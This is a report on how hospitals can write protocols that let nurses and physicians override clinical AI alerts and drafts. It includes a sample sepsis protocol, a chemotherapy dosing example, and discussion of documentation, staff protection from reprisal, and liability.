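A missing alert is not advice against treatment. The sepsis model described earlier gave no alert for 47 of every 70 patients with sepsis. A physician who treats one of these patients has not overridden the model and shouldn't have to enter a reason for the decision in the software.

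### Scope and roles

A scope clause can cover every AI tool in the hospital, one tool, or one output and the action attached to it. A hospital-wide clause is quicker to write, but staff often don't know which software uses AI. The narrowest version works best, because a sepsis alert and the fluid treatment linked to it need different rules.

The clause should also name the patients on whom the hospital has tested the tool, not just repeat the supplier's statement of intended use. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that trial protocols should set thresholds and responses in advance, so that a gap in performance between groups of patients leads to a stated response, such as restricted use. A hospital can do the same. For example, its protocol could state that if the sepsis tool misses more than a set share of cases in dialysis patients, the hospital will stop using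 it for them.

Holding an action, replacing it with another and closing the alert are separate powers that can belong to different people. Much of the argument about who may override comes from treating them as one. The nurse who would have to give fluids after a sepsis alert should be able to hold them without permission. Choosing another treatment requires a licence to prescribe. Closing the alert means deciding that nobody needs to investigate further, so it should also fall to a prescriber.

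Pan and colleagues give physicians the final decision and have nurses and pharmacists help review high-risk cases. That works for chemotherapy, which staff prepare over hours, but in an emergency department a nurse may be the only person who has examined the patient. The worst version of this clause requires the nurse to get permission from whoever gave the disputed instruction.

### Grounds for overriding

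Four grounds should be enough for a clinician to override alone in most cases: a fact missing from the data, a patient outside the tested population, the patient's refusal or values, and a suspected malfunction. Clinicians already give similar reasons. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, collected comments from primary care physicians who overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. One wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning the patient had reacted dangerously to the recommended type of drug. Others wrote that the patient refused or didn't have kidney disease.

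When overriding the AI, the clinician should record the specific fact it did not account for, such as "dialysis patient" rather than "clinical judgment", so that colleagues know what to check. If the patient falls outside the population the AI was tested on, staff have reason to distrust its estimate, but not to assume that the patient is well. The clinician still has to examine the patient and decide without the estimate.

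A patient's refusal is enough if the patient understands the choice and is able to make it. Staff should record whether the patient refused the treatment or the use of AI, since a patient who doesn't want software involved may still want the treatment.

Alert malfunctions are often mundane. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than the reason for admission. In Kusterbeck's *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (2023), the informatics researcher Dean Sittig explains that most drug-interaction alerts ignore whether a patient swallows a drug or rubs it on the skin. A clinician can safely override a faulty alert like these many times, but unless someone reports the fault, the next clinician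 will get the same alert.

Other grounds for an override require a second clinician's opinion. The main one is a different reading of the same facts, particularly when the hospital's accuracy data don't clearly favour either side. Clinicians should also get a second opinion when they are working outside their specialty or when the override would leave a severe illness untreated. "This alert is usually wrong" is a reason to have the alert fixed, but not a sufficient reason to override it for an individual patient.

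The second opinion can easily become a formality. The colleague who gives it should examine the patient, or read the scan, before hearing which option the AI recommended. A junior doctor whom the first physician supervises is a poor choice for this role.

### Time limits and emergencies

Each override that needs another person should have a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. Without that rule, whoever is most senior or most stubborn will tend to decide. The group can write the rule so that the AI's recommendation goes ahead, nothing happens, or the decision goes to someone who is always available. For urgent treatment, it is usually best to give the decision to a rapid response team (staff who go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital).

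Software can help by calling staff instead of starting treatment, since a false alarm that brings a nurse to the bedside is much less dangerous than one that starts a drug. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically activated a rapid response team. The alerts were associated with more activations and fewer inpatient deaths, though this doesn't prove that they prevented the deaths.

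Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *Medicine Beyond Machines*, suggest protocols under which human judgment overrides AI in high-stakes or novel situations. That makes sense for a disease that is new to the software, but it is too broad as a general rule for emergencies, because a sepsis alert exists to catch emergencies that busy people miss.

An emergency clause should let the clinician act first and do the paperwork and any consultation afterwards. Pan and colleagues warn that staff may overuse such a clause, underuse it or apply it inconsistently. The clause should therefore define an emergency by the patient's condition, such as very low blood pressure, and someone should review every use.

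### What to record

The group can ask for free text, a reason code or nothing. Most research on recorded reasons concerns drug alerts that follow fixed rules. In that research, completed fields often contained little information.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared recorded override reasons with patients' charts at primary care practices in the Boston area. The study took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so its results may not apply to typical prescribers. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Of 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with that reason, the charts showed monitoring in only 43. In the other 78, the prescriber may have meant to monitor and forgotten, but the record still listed a safeguard that the patient never received. If a hospital offers this reason, selecting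 it should open the order for the test.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed a comment for about one override in 300, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians at another hospital gave free-text reasons for 0.6% of overrides.

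These clinicians documented their overrides poorly, but their decisions may still have been sound. Pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the Saudi overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. In Boston, prescribers chose "other" without explanation 80 times, and reviewers found a likely reason in the patient's notes in 70 of those cases.

The few useful comments can help reveal faults in an alert. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers traced the problem to a logic error. *Cranky comments* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019) reports that strongly negative comments were associated with faulty rules, but the number of comments was not.

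Language models can now summarise the comments staff write on alerts, so volume is no longer a good reason to ignore them. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments in a year. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, experts rated its summaries more complete than those of two physicians, and language models have improved a great deal since.

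The time it takes to record an override also matters. If staff overrode all 158 false alerts in every 1,000 hospital stays, a two-minute form would take more than five hours in total, and a ten-second code about 26 minutes. The extra effort may also push clinicians to agree with the AI. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of AI suggestions by 23%. However, their clinicians were simulated, and the program turned weakly supported overrides into acceptances, so the increase is partly a result of the program's design.

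The best compromise is probably a short list of codes, each stating a fact, with an optional comment. "Other" should require a few words, and "clinical judgment" shouldn't be on the list. Staff should also be able to give their reason after seeing the patient. The blood pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied appeared when a physician opened the chart, and wouldn't close until the physician accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. One physician complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

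Many of those physicians seem to have meant "not yet" rather than "no". They overrode 59.6% of the alerts, mostly saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Yet patients whose physicians saw the alerts got the recommended kind of order more often than other patients (49.9% compared with 34.6%). A protocol should offer "not yet" as an answer and set a time for asking again. Otherwise, clinicians can keep putting off the decision. Deferring this alert required no reason, and physicians deferred some alerts at visit after visit.

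Clinicians can also accept a recommendation carelessly. The alert came with orders already ticked, and Samal and colleagues found four prescriptions that physicians had apparently signed by mistake. One patient noticed a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken. High-risk orders should therefore never be ticked in advance, and a clinician who accepts one should record which finding in this patient supports it. Sittig's standard for the medical record is a good one for both accepting and overriding. The record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided what to do.

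### What to tell the patient

In September 2026, health leaders were still debating whether hospitals should disclose AI use (Bruce, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*, 2026). Pan and colleagues think a brief mention is enough for low-risk uses such as summarising notes. For recommendations with serious consequences, they want physicians to tell patients that AI supported the analysis, that the physician reviewed it, that uncertainty or other interpretations remain, and that the patient may ask questions or, where law and ethics allow, decline the use of AI.

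Their sample wording tells the patient that a tool helped check some information and that the physician reviewed it. After an override, that wording would not tell the patient that the physician and the tool disagreed, so the physician should add what the software recommended, what the team is doing instead, and why. For example, the physician could say, "The software suggested a lot of fluid. Your kidneys can't clear it, so we're raising your blood pressure with a drug and watching you closely."

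The protocol should require staff to tell a patient about a disagreement between the clinician and the AI when it affects a choice the patient can make, when it delays or changes a significant treatment, or when the patient asks. In an emergency, the conversation can wait until the patient is stable. Staff don't need to tell patients about every false alarm. With seven out of eight sepsis alerts wrong, doing so would frighten many people who have no decision to make.

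### Escalation and the ethics committee

Clinical disputes should go up a clinical chain that ends with a named senior physician on duty. A suspected fault in the tool should go to someone who can switch it off at any hour, and the protocol should give that person's phone number. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health IT leaders now design the off switch before launch.

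The ethics committee should get disputes that more medical information wouldn't settle, such as when a patient refuses a recommended treatment but may not understand the choice, a family wants the AI's more aggressive option and the team doesn't, or a tool ranks one patient above another for a bed. The committee should also hear about any ground for overriding the AI that staff keep disputing, because the protocol may be unfair or unclear. A clause that only tells staff to "consult ethics if concerned" will probably lead to either no calls or calls about medical questions, such as how to manage blood pressure.

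### A one-page protocol for a sepsis alert

The following protocol is an example written for this report. It covers adults in an emergency department. "Prescriber" means a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The hospital's physicians would need to set the number that counts as "low blood pressure."

1. Scope. The alert asks staff to check for sepsis. It is not a diagnosis. Treat suspected sepsis whether or not the alert appears. The hospital has not tested the alert on pregnant patients.
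2. First ten minutes. A nurse examines the patient, takes blood and looks for the grounds in clause 4. If there are none and blood pressure is low, the nurse starts the standard fluids.
3. Roles. Any registered nurse may hold the fluids without permission. The nurse must call a prescriber at once and continue the tests and monitoring. Nobody may tell the nurse to start the fluids until a prescriber has decided. Only a prescriber may change the treatment or close the alert.
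4. Grounds for holding fluids. (a) Dialysis, heart failure, fluid in the lungs or another fact that makes fluids risky. (b) The patient belongs to an untested group. (c) The patient refuses. (d) The alert seems to have the wrong patient or wrong data.
5. Second physician. The prescriber consults a senior physician before giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure, closing the alert on such a patient, or giving the full volume at once despite a risk in 4(a). If the patient can't wait, treat first and consult straight afterwards.
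6. Time. The prescriber decides within 5 minutes if blood pressure is low, and otherwise within 30. If nobody responds in time, the nurse calls the rapid response team, which decides.
7. Record. The nurse selects the ground. The prescriber writes the volume and the reason in one note, including any reason for giving the full volume despite a risk. Both may do this after treating the patient.
8. Patient. The prescriber tells the patient or family about any treatment the team held or changed, and why.
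9. Disagreement. A nurse who still thinks the order is dangerous may call the senior physician on duty, who decides. Another clinician may start the treatment meanwhile. Report faults to the on-call informatics lead, who can switch off the alert. Call the ethics consultant if the dispute is about the patient's wishes.

The protocol leaves out what happens to staff afterwards, because protection from reprisal needs its own rules.

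Clause 7 also has to fit US reporting rules. To meet Medicare's sepsis quality measure, hospitals normally have to give patients with septic shock or similarly severe signs 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. According to ICD10monitor's *Important Update*, a smaller volume has also met the measure since 2022 if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documents the reason. A bedside nurse's note would not be enough. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* describes a convenient way to document the reason, in which prescribers who order less than the standard dose select one within the order.

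### The patient with the dialysis catheter

The table applies the protocol to Adam Hart's case in Nevada, as Scientific American reported it.

| What happened | Clause | What the protocol would change |
|---|---|---|
| An alert appeared for a woman with dangerously low blood pressure | 1, 2 | Nothing yet; a nurse examines her before starting fluids |
| Hart saw the dialysis catheter | 4(a) | Hart has a listed ground for holding the fluids |
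| The charge nurse told Hart to start them anyway | 3 | The charge nurse can't give that instruction until a prescriber decides |
| Hart refused | 3 | Hart may hold the fluids, but must call a prescriber and continue the tests |
| A physician overheard and stepped in | 6 | A prescriber has to decide within five minutes, so Hart doesn't depend on luck |
| The physician ordered dopamine | 3, 5 | The physician may do so, but consults a senior colleague about giving no fluids |
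| Nobody reported what the record contained or what the patient heard | 7, 8 | Hart selects 4(a); the physician writes the reason and tells the patient or family |

A March 2025 IBJ news story, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of intravenous fluids after the physician intervened. If that is what happened, clause 5 would require only a written reason, not a second physician, because the patient got some fluid but not the full volume at once.

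Dopamine without fluids is a bigger departure from usual care. Current international guidelines advise giving fluids before drugs that raise blood pressure, according to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*. They suggest norepinephrine as the first such drug, according to Guideline Central's *Mar 2026 SCCM/ESICM sepsis guideline spotlight* (2026). The physician may have had good reasons for using dopamine, but a senior colleague might well have asked about the choice. Hart was right to stop the fluids, but that doesn't settle what should have replaced them.

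### A nurse who is wrong

Suppose the next dialysis patient has a fever, very low blood pressure and clear lungs, and has been vomiting for two days. This patient has lost a lot of fluid and needs some of it replaced, but a nurse who remembers Hart's case sees the catheter and concludes that dialysis patients should never have extra fluids.

The nurse's general belief is also less certain than it sounds. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, reports that many studies found no significant difference in complications after the standard dose between patients with kidney or heart failure and those without. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* reports that dialysis patients' outcomes in one large sepsis trial did not depend on how much fluid they received. But no prospective study has specifically tested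 fluids in dialysis patients, and in ordinary care, doctors may give the full dose mainly to patients who look able to tolerate it. *ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients* notes that the standard dose itself rests mostly on observational data. Dialysis is therefore a good reason to pause and ask, but not to refuse all fluids.

Under clause 4(a), the nurse may hold the fluids. Clause 3 requires a call to a prescriber, and clause 6 gives the prescriber five minutes. The physician examines the patient, orders a small volume and plans to check the lungs before giving more. Clause 5 doesn't apply because the patient is getting some fluid, but not the full volume at once. If the nurse still objects, clause 9 allows a call to the senior physician while a colleague starts the infusion. The mistake delays the patient's treatment by a few minutes.

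The nurse would put the patient at far greater risk by closing the alert as a false alarm, which clause 3 prohibits. *Sepsis in hemodialysis patients* cites a study in which death rates from sepsis were 100 to 300 times higher among dialysis patients than in the general public. Kidney failure makes fluids risky, but dialysis patients are also more prone to infection. A nurse could still hold the fluids and forget to call, so the software should page the prescriber when someone selects a ground for holding them.

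### A system that drafts chemotherapy orders

Pan and colleagues describe an oncology service where a generative AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function. The draft looks plausible but may not reflect the hospital's own rules, recent dose changes or the trend in the patient's blood tests.

A calculation shows how much one outdated number can matter. Oncologists commonly set the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, with this formula:

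dose in mg = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate in ml per minute + 25)

Suppose the target is 5 and the patient's filtration rate has fallen from 90 to 45. The correct dose is 5 × 70 = 350 mg. If the system uses last month's result, it drafts 5 × 115 = 575 mg, which is 64% too much. The draft would not look odd, because 575 mg is an ordinary dose for someone with healthy kidneys.

Pan and colleagues class chemotherapy dosing as a task that hospitals shouldn't delegate to AI. The system may offer information or options, but a physician must make the decision and explicitly take responsibility for it, with a second review if the case is high-stakes or contested. The table shows how the clauses of the sepsis protocol would change.

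| Clause | Sepsis alert | Drafted chemotherapy order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One alert and the fluids attached to it | Named drugs and one software version; an update needs new tests |
| Who may hold it | The nurse | The pharmacist, the chemotherapy nurse or the oncologist |
| What counts as an override | Holding the fluids or changing the treatment | Any change to the drug, dose, route or timing; rewording doesn't count |
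| Reason for accepting | Only if the patient has a listed risk | Always, including the kidney result used and its date |
| Second clinician | For the riskiest choices | For every order, even if everyone agrees |
| If time runs out | The rapid response team decides | The patient gets no dose until the oncologist and pharmacist resolve it |
| Patient | Often told afterwards | Told before consenting |

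The hospital needs to define what counts as an override here because an oncologist edits a draft instead of closing an alert. If the oncologist changes 575 mg to 350 mg and signs, the final order looks as though the AI had suggested 350 mg. The software should keep the original draft so that reviewers can see the correction.

The second clinician has to check every order because the most dangerous drafts are the ones nobody questions. Pan and colleagues would involve pharmacists, nurses and specialists in prespecified high-risk cases, such as changes to a chemotherapy dose. The pharmacist should calculate the dose from the latest blood tests before opening the draft, since a pharmacist who starts from the draft's 575 mg may only check the arithmetic.

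A draft can also leave something out, such as a drug to prevent vomiting or a blood test before the next cycle. Staff can't override an item that isn't there, so they need the hospital's standard checklist for the regimen beside the draft. When a dose is disputed, holding the order is safer than giving it, but a long delay can let the cancer grow. The protocol should require the oncologist and pharmacist to settle the dispute by the next working day, with a second oncologist deciding if they can't.

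## Protecting staff who override and staff who follow

The sepsis protocol allows a nurse to withhold fluids without permission, but a nurse who expects trouble for doing so may well start them anyway. Staff who follow the AI need protection too. Suppose a nurse checks a patient, finds nothing to contradict the alert and gives fluids, which then harm the patient. If the hospital punishes that nurse, others will learn to keep quiet about the tool's mistakes.

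### Why staff may not use the right

Staff who mainly wanted to avoid blame would follow the AI every time, because managers hear more about wrong overrides than about right ones. About 70 of every 80 alerts from the sepsis model described earlier are false. If a nurse follows all 80, about 70 patients without sepsis get a blood test, and probably nobody asks about them. If the nurse overrides 71 alerts and is right about 70, managers will ask about the one patient who had sepsis.

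Melissa Beebe in Sacramento drew a patient's blood in response to an alert, even though the draw could expose him to infection and add to his costs. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Rank adds to the pressure. A charge nurse who wants the fluids started may also assign the other nurse's patients and have a say in that nurse's performance review.

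Productivity targets can remove the time that an override needs. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that has physicians review an AI's output instead of assessing patients themselves, then gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. As an invented example, suppose a full assessment takes 30 minutes and a review takes 10, and the clinic raises the daily list from 16 patients to 40. The reviews fill 400 minutes of an eight-hour day. The other 80 minutes are enough to turn four reviews into full assessments, so a physician who seriously doubts the AI a fifth time will run late.

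Some staff don't want to override the algorithm. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a trauma centre in Lansing, Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust it over their own observations. This is one trainer's impression, but if he is right, those nurses need practice with wrong recommendations more than they need protection from their managers.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried a tool called Concern that is based on nurses' judgment. It scores a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and from notes such as "seems off". Nurses hesitated to use it until hospital leaders assured them that it was there to support their judgment. Early results suggest that it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. But a low score on an overloaded ward may only mean that nurses had no time to check on the patient.

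### What nurses report

The National Nurses United survey's figures on overriding, described earlier, cover only the nurses who said AI had prompted them to make bad choices for patients, about 250 of the 1,042. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of nurses.

| Answer | Share of the 250 | Nurses | Share of all 1,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could override | 17% | 43 | 4% |
| Needed permission from a physician or supervisor | 34% | 85 | 8% |
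| Could not override | 31% | 78 | 7% |
| Other or no answer | 18% | 45 | 4% |

So the survey doesn't show that a third of nurses are forbidden to override AI. It may also overstate the problem among nurses who disagree with a tool, since a nurse who can reject a bad recommendation is less likely to remember it as pressure to make a bad choice. The question covered both staffing and patient care, so some of the 250 may have been thinking of software that decides how many nurses a shift needs.

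The union ran a separate survey of more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. About half said their employer used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed, and 69% of that group said their own assessments differed from the computer's, according to Advisory Board (2024). The software relied on up-to-date charts, so when a nurse was too busy to chart, patients could look less ill and the hospital might send fewer nurses. National Nurses United reported in its magazine that 29% in the same survey said they could not override the system when they disagreed. This is close to the 31% in the earlier survey, but the questions differed too much to show a trend.

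In its press release on the 2024 survey, the union called for an immediate pause on bringing AI into health care. To learn its own position, a hospital should survey its nurses anonymously, asking whether they may override each tool and what they think would happen if they were wrong. Where their answers differ from the written policy, rewriting the policy won't be enough.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a longer account in November 2026. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) lists the AI tools that nurses encounter, based on focus groups, industry and news sources, and workshop feedback. It also examines three products in depth, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night. She had asked not to work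 that shift, but could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software.

Susan is a composite, so her story can show how tools pile up over a shift but not how many nurses have nights like hers. Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They cite the union's 2024 survey and Scientific American's article on Adam Hart, so the claim adds little evidence beyond those sources. Susan's trouble with the schedule is more useful to a drafting group, because an override protocol for treatment doesn't cover scheduling software, which helps determine whether anyone has time to override.

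Hospitals tend to answer such complaints by pointing to human authority. UC Davis Medical Center said that final authority rests with "the human physicians and nurses", and that a nurse who thinks an alert makes no sense should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. This does not settle what happens when the nurse and the physician disagree.

### What a court would ask

In malpractice cases, courts judge clinicians against the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A patient who sues normally has to prove that the clinician fell below that standard and that this caused harm. Courts rely heavily on expert witnesses to decide what the standard was.

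| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician followed it** | Usually no case, even if the patient does badly | The patient may sue. Would a competent clinician have noticed the error? |
| **The clinician overrode it** | The patient may sue. Did the clinician have a good reason at the time? | Usually no case, unless the alternative was also poor care |

A wrong decision isn't automatically negligent. Hart's hospital could defend a physician who withheld fluids because a patient had a dialysis catheter, even if the patient turned out to need them. Careless decisions that end well rarely reach court, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how carefully staff use AI.

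*The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) says the standard of care could come to include the use of AI. If most hospitals used an accurate tool for spotting brain bleeds, for example, a radiologist who ignored it without a reason might fall below the standard. Courts have not settled whether a health care organisation must act on every AI alert, according to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site.

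For now, the clinician who signs off on an AI recommendation is in the weakest legal position. Silverboard, a lawyer, told Medical Economics (2026) that several states make a medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting AI recommendations, and that many vendors' contracts require a physician's sign-off and include broad disclaimers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, though another court could interpret another contract differently.

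### How mock jurors judge physicians

In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 US adults one of four short accounts of a physician who gets treatment advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants judged the physician more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. HIT Consultant concludes that a physician faces legal risk either way when an AI recommends departing from established care.

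A 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University is closer to the cases in the table above. His team asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it. The table below gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

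| Missed diagnosis | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI gained little or no protection from it, and the small differences could be due to chance. Those who missed something the AI had found were much more likely to lose. It is therefore reasonable for clinicians to fear overriding a correct AI.

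But the experiment tested only missed diagnoses. It did not test the other form of overtrust, in which a radiologist follows an AI's false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. Participants in both experiments read a summary on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also end without a verdict. Neither experiment tested nurses. Recording a specific reason at the time would probably help a clinician who overrode a correct AI, but that also needs testing.

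### The AMA's plan for dividing liability

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as a more detailed follow-up to the AMA's recent guidance on governing clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard between the software and the patient when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

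In November the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors that result. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

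That example is strong because the hospital and the vendor decide which results reach the software, so they can fix the problem and the physician can't. But under the proposed protection, a physician who follows the tool as intended would be legally safer than today, while one who overrides it and is wrong would apparently gain no protection. That could make following the AI the safer legal choice in doubtful cases, unless the law also protected reasonable overrides. The framework's three parties also don't include nurses, who are often the first to see the alert.

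The AMA represents physicians, but hospitals and device makers would also like someone else to carry the risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because outsiders can have trouble spotting flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants regulators to keep their current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and not to impose monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

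*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses if someone sues. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 20% to the physician. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays $800,000 and the developer pays nothing. The patient still gets the money, but the developer has lost a financial reason to fix the software.

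Hospitals can ask the vendor to indemnify them, although vendors may resist a broad indemnity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. The law firm also recommends that the clause cover claims about algorithmic bias. A physician's opinion article, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), argues that blanket disclaimers suited software that scheduled appointments but don't suit software that writes suicide risk assessments. A hospital that has agreed to pay for the vendor's mistakes has another reason to blame the clinician, so the drafting group's lawyer should read the contract before the group promises staff anything.

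### Whether shared liability leaves anyone answerable

Giorgetti and colleagues make the fullest case against leaving liability with the physician alone. They contrast decision support software with an X-ray, which a physician has to interpret. The software combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that a physician could follow without further thought. They conclude that the software shares in making the decision, so the physician should not bear all the liability. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person whose main function is to absorb blame for a machine. The term would fit the physician in their imagined clinic, who signs off AI outputs too fast to check them.

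The Institute for Healthcare Improvement has called relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI "an unreliable safety strategy", according to the nursing website article *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. That weakens the case for holding clinicians solely liable.

When responsibility is shared, nobody may answer for the harm. The developer can point to its licence, the hospital to the physician's signature and the physician to an algorithm that nobody can interpret. The patient then has to pursue three parties instead of one. Martin Hilbert, a professor at UC Davis who spoke to Bettelheim, thinks courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but he also says fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model. Giorgetti and colleagues concede that it's unclear how to measure each party's share of responsibility.

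The old rule of joint and several liability solves part of this problem. It lets a patient collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault, which then has to recover the others' shares. Not every US state applies the rule in full. Even where the rule gets the patient paid, someone still has to explain what happened and stop it from happening again.

A hospital can deal with that itself by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. The clinician answers for examining the patient and for the reason they record. A named manager answers for staffing and training, and a named member of the AI governance committee answers for the tool's testing and known faults. If fluids harm a dialysis patient and the committee already knew that the alert ignored dialysis, the committee member should have to explain why the alert was still running unchanged. Shared liability is better than sole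 liability if the hospital divides it this way, but without named duties the critics are probably right.

### What a hospital can promise

The following clauses would complete the one-page sepsis protocol. They are an example written for this report, and a lawyer should adapt them to local law and employment agreements.

10. No reprisal. Nobody may punish a member of staff for overriding or following the alert in good faith, even if the decision was wrong. Punishment includes worse shifts, a poor evaluation and a contract that the hospital declines to renew.
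11. Good faith. Staff act in good faith if they examine the patient as far as time allows, have an honest clinical reason and record it truthfully. A step missed through workload or an honest mistake is not bad faith.
12. Calling a senior. Nobody may criticise a nurse for calling the senior physician on duty. The nursing supervisor finds cover for the nurse's other patients during the dispute.
13. Safety review. Reviewers examine the tool, the staffing and the decision. They do not pass names or statements to managers, except where they find falsified records, intoxication, deliberate harm or a conscious disregard of serious danger.
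14. Targets. No manager may set an individual target for overriding or following the alert. Productivity figures must allow for time spent on disagreements.
15. Complaints. Anyone who suspects reprisal may go to a named person outside the department, who replies within 14 days and can reverse the decision.

Clause 10 covers both choices because, if it protected only overrides, staff would infer that following the AI was suspect. Clause 11 would protect the nurse described earlier, who wrongly believed that dialysis patients should never have extra fluids and who would get some teaching. It would not protect a nurse who closed the alert without seeing the patient and then falsely recorded an examination. UC Davis makes a similar exception for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". Some exception is necessary, but a manager angry about a death may judge almost any override blatant,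 so someone outside the department should decide when the exception applies.

The main objection to clause 13 is that it could keep a dangerous clinician at work. The hospital can't use what the clinician told the safety reviewers, but it can still start a separate investigation from the medical record or a colleague's complaint, and restrict the clinician's duties during it. The hospital gives up some evidence against a few bad clinicians to get honest accounts from everyone else, which seems worthwhile when the same faulty alert will fire again.

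Texas's "safe harbor" rules for nurses offer a legal model. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach the nurse's duty to a patient can ask for a peer review before carrying it out. The employer may not retaliate, and the nursing board may not discipline the nurse for that conduct while the protection applies. The patient can still sue.

A hospital can promise its employees a lawyer and coverage for damages, as far as its insurance allows, but it can't promise immunity in court or prevent a licensing board from investigating. It also can't keep the override record secret. US law keeps some safety reviews out of lawsuits if the hospital sets them up correctly, but not the patient's medical record. Staff should assume that the patient's lawyer will read the reason they entered.

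The protocol may also become evidence in a lawsuit. If it gives a prescriber five minutes to decide and nobody is available at night, the patient's lawyer can use the hospital's own rule to argue that the care was negligent. That's a good reason to remove any deadline the hospital doesn't have the staff to meet.

Agency nurses and physicians from outside groups need separate protection because the hospital doesn't employ them. A hospital that promises no reprisal can still ask an agency not to send a particular nurse back, so clause 10 should cover such requests, and the agency's contract should repeat the clause. Otherwise the promise won't protect some of the staff least able to argue with a charge nurse.

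## Auditing overrides and revising the protocol

A hospital's log should include every recommendation, even those staff followed, because reviewing only the overrides or only the cases that ended badly will lead the hospital to misjudge both its staff and its software. Software can record most of what reviewers need, including the tool's version, the time, the unit, what the clinician did next and the final diagnosis. Staff add only the reason for an override, which they already give at the bedside. Reviewers also need some cases from outside the log, because the only way to find patients the tool missed is through their diagnoses.

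### What an override rate hides

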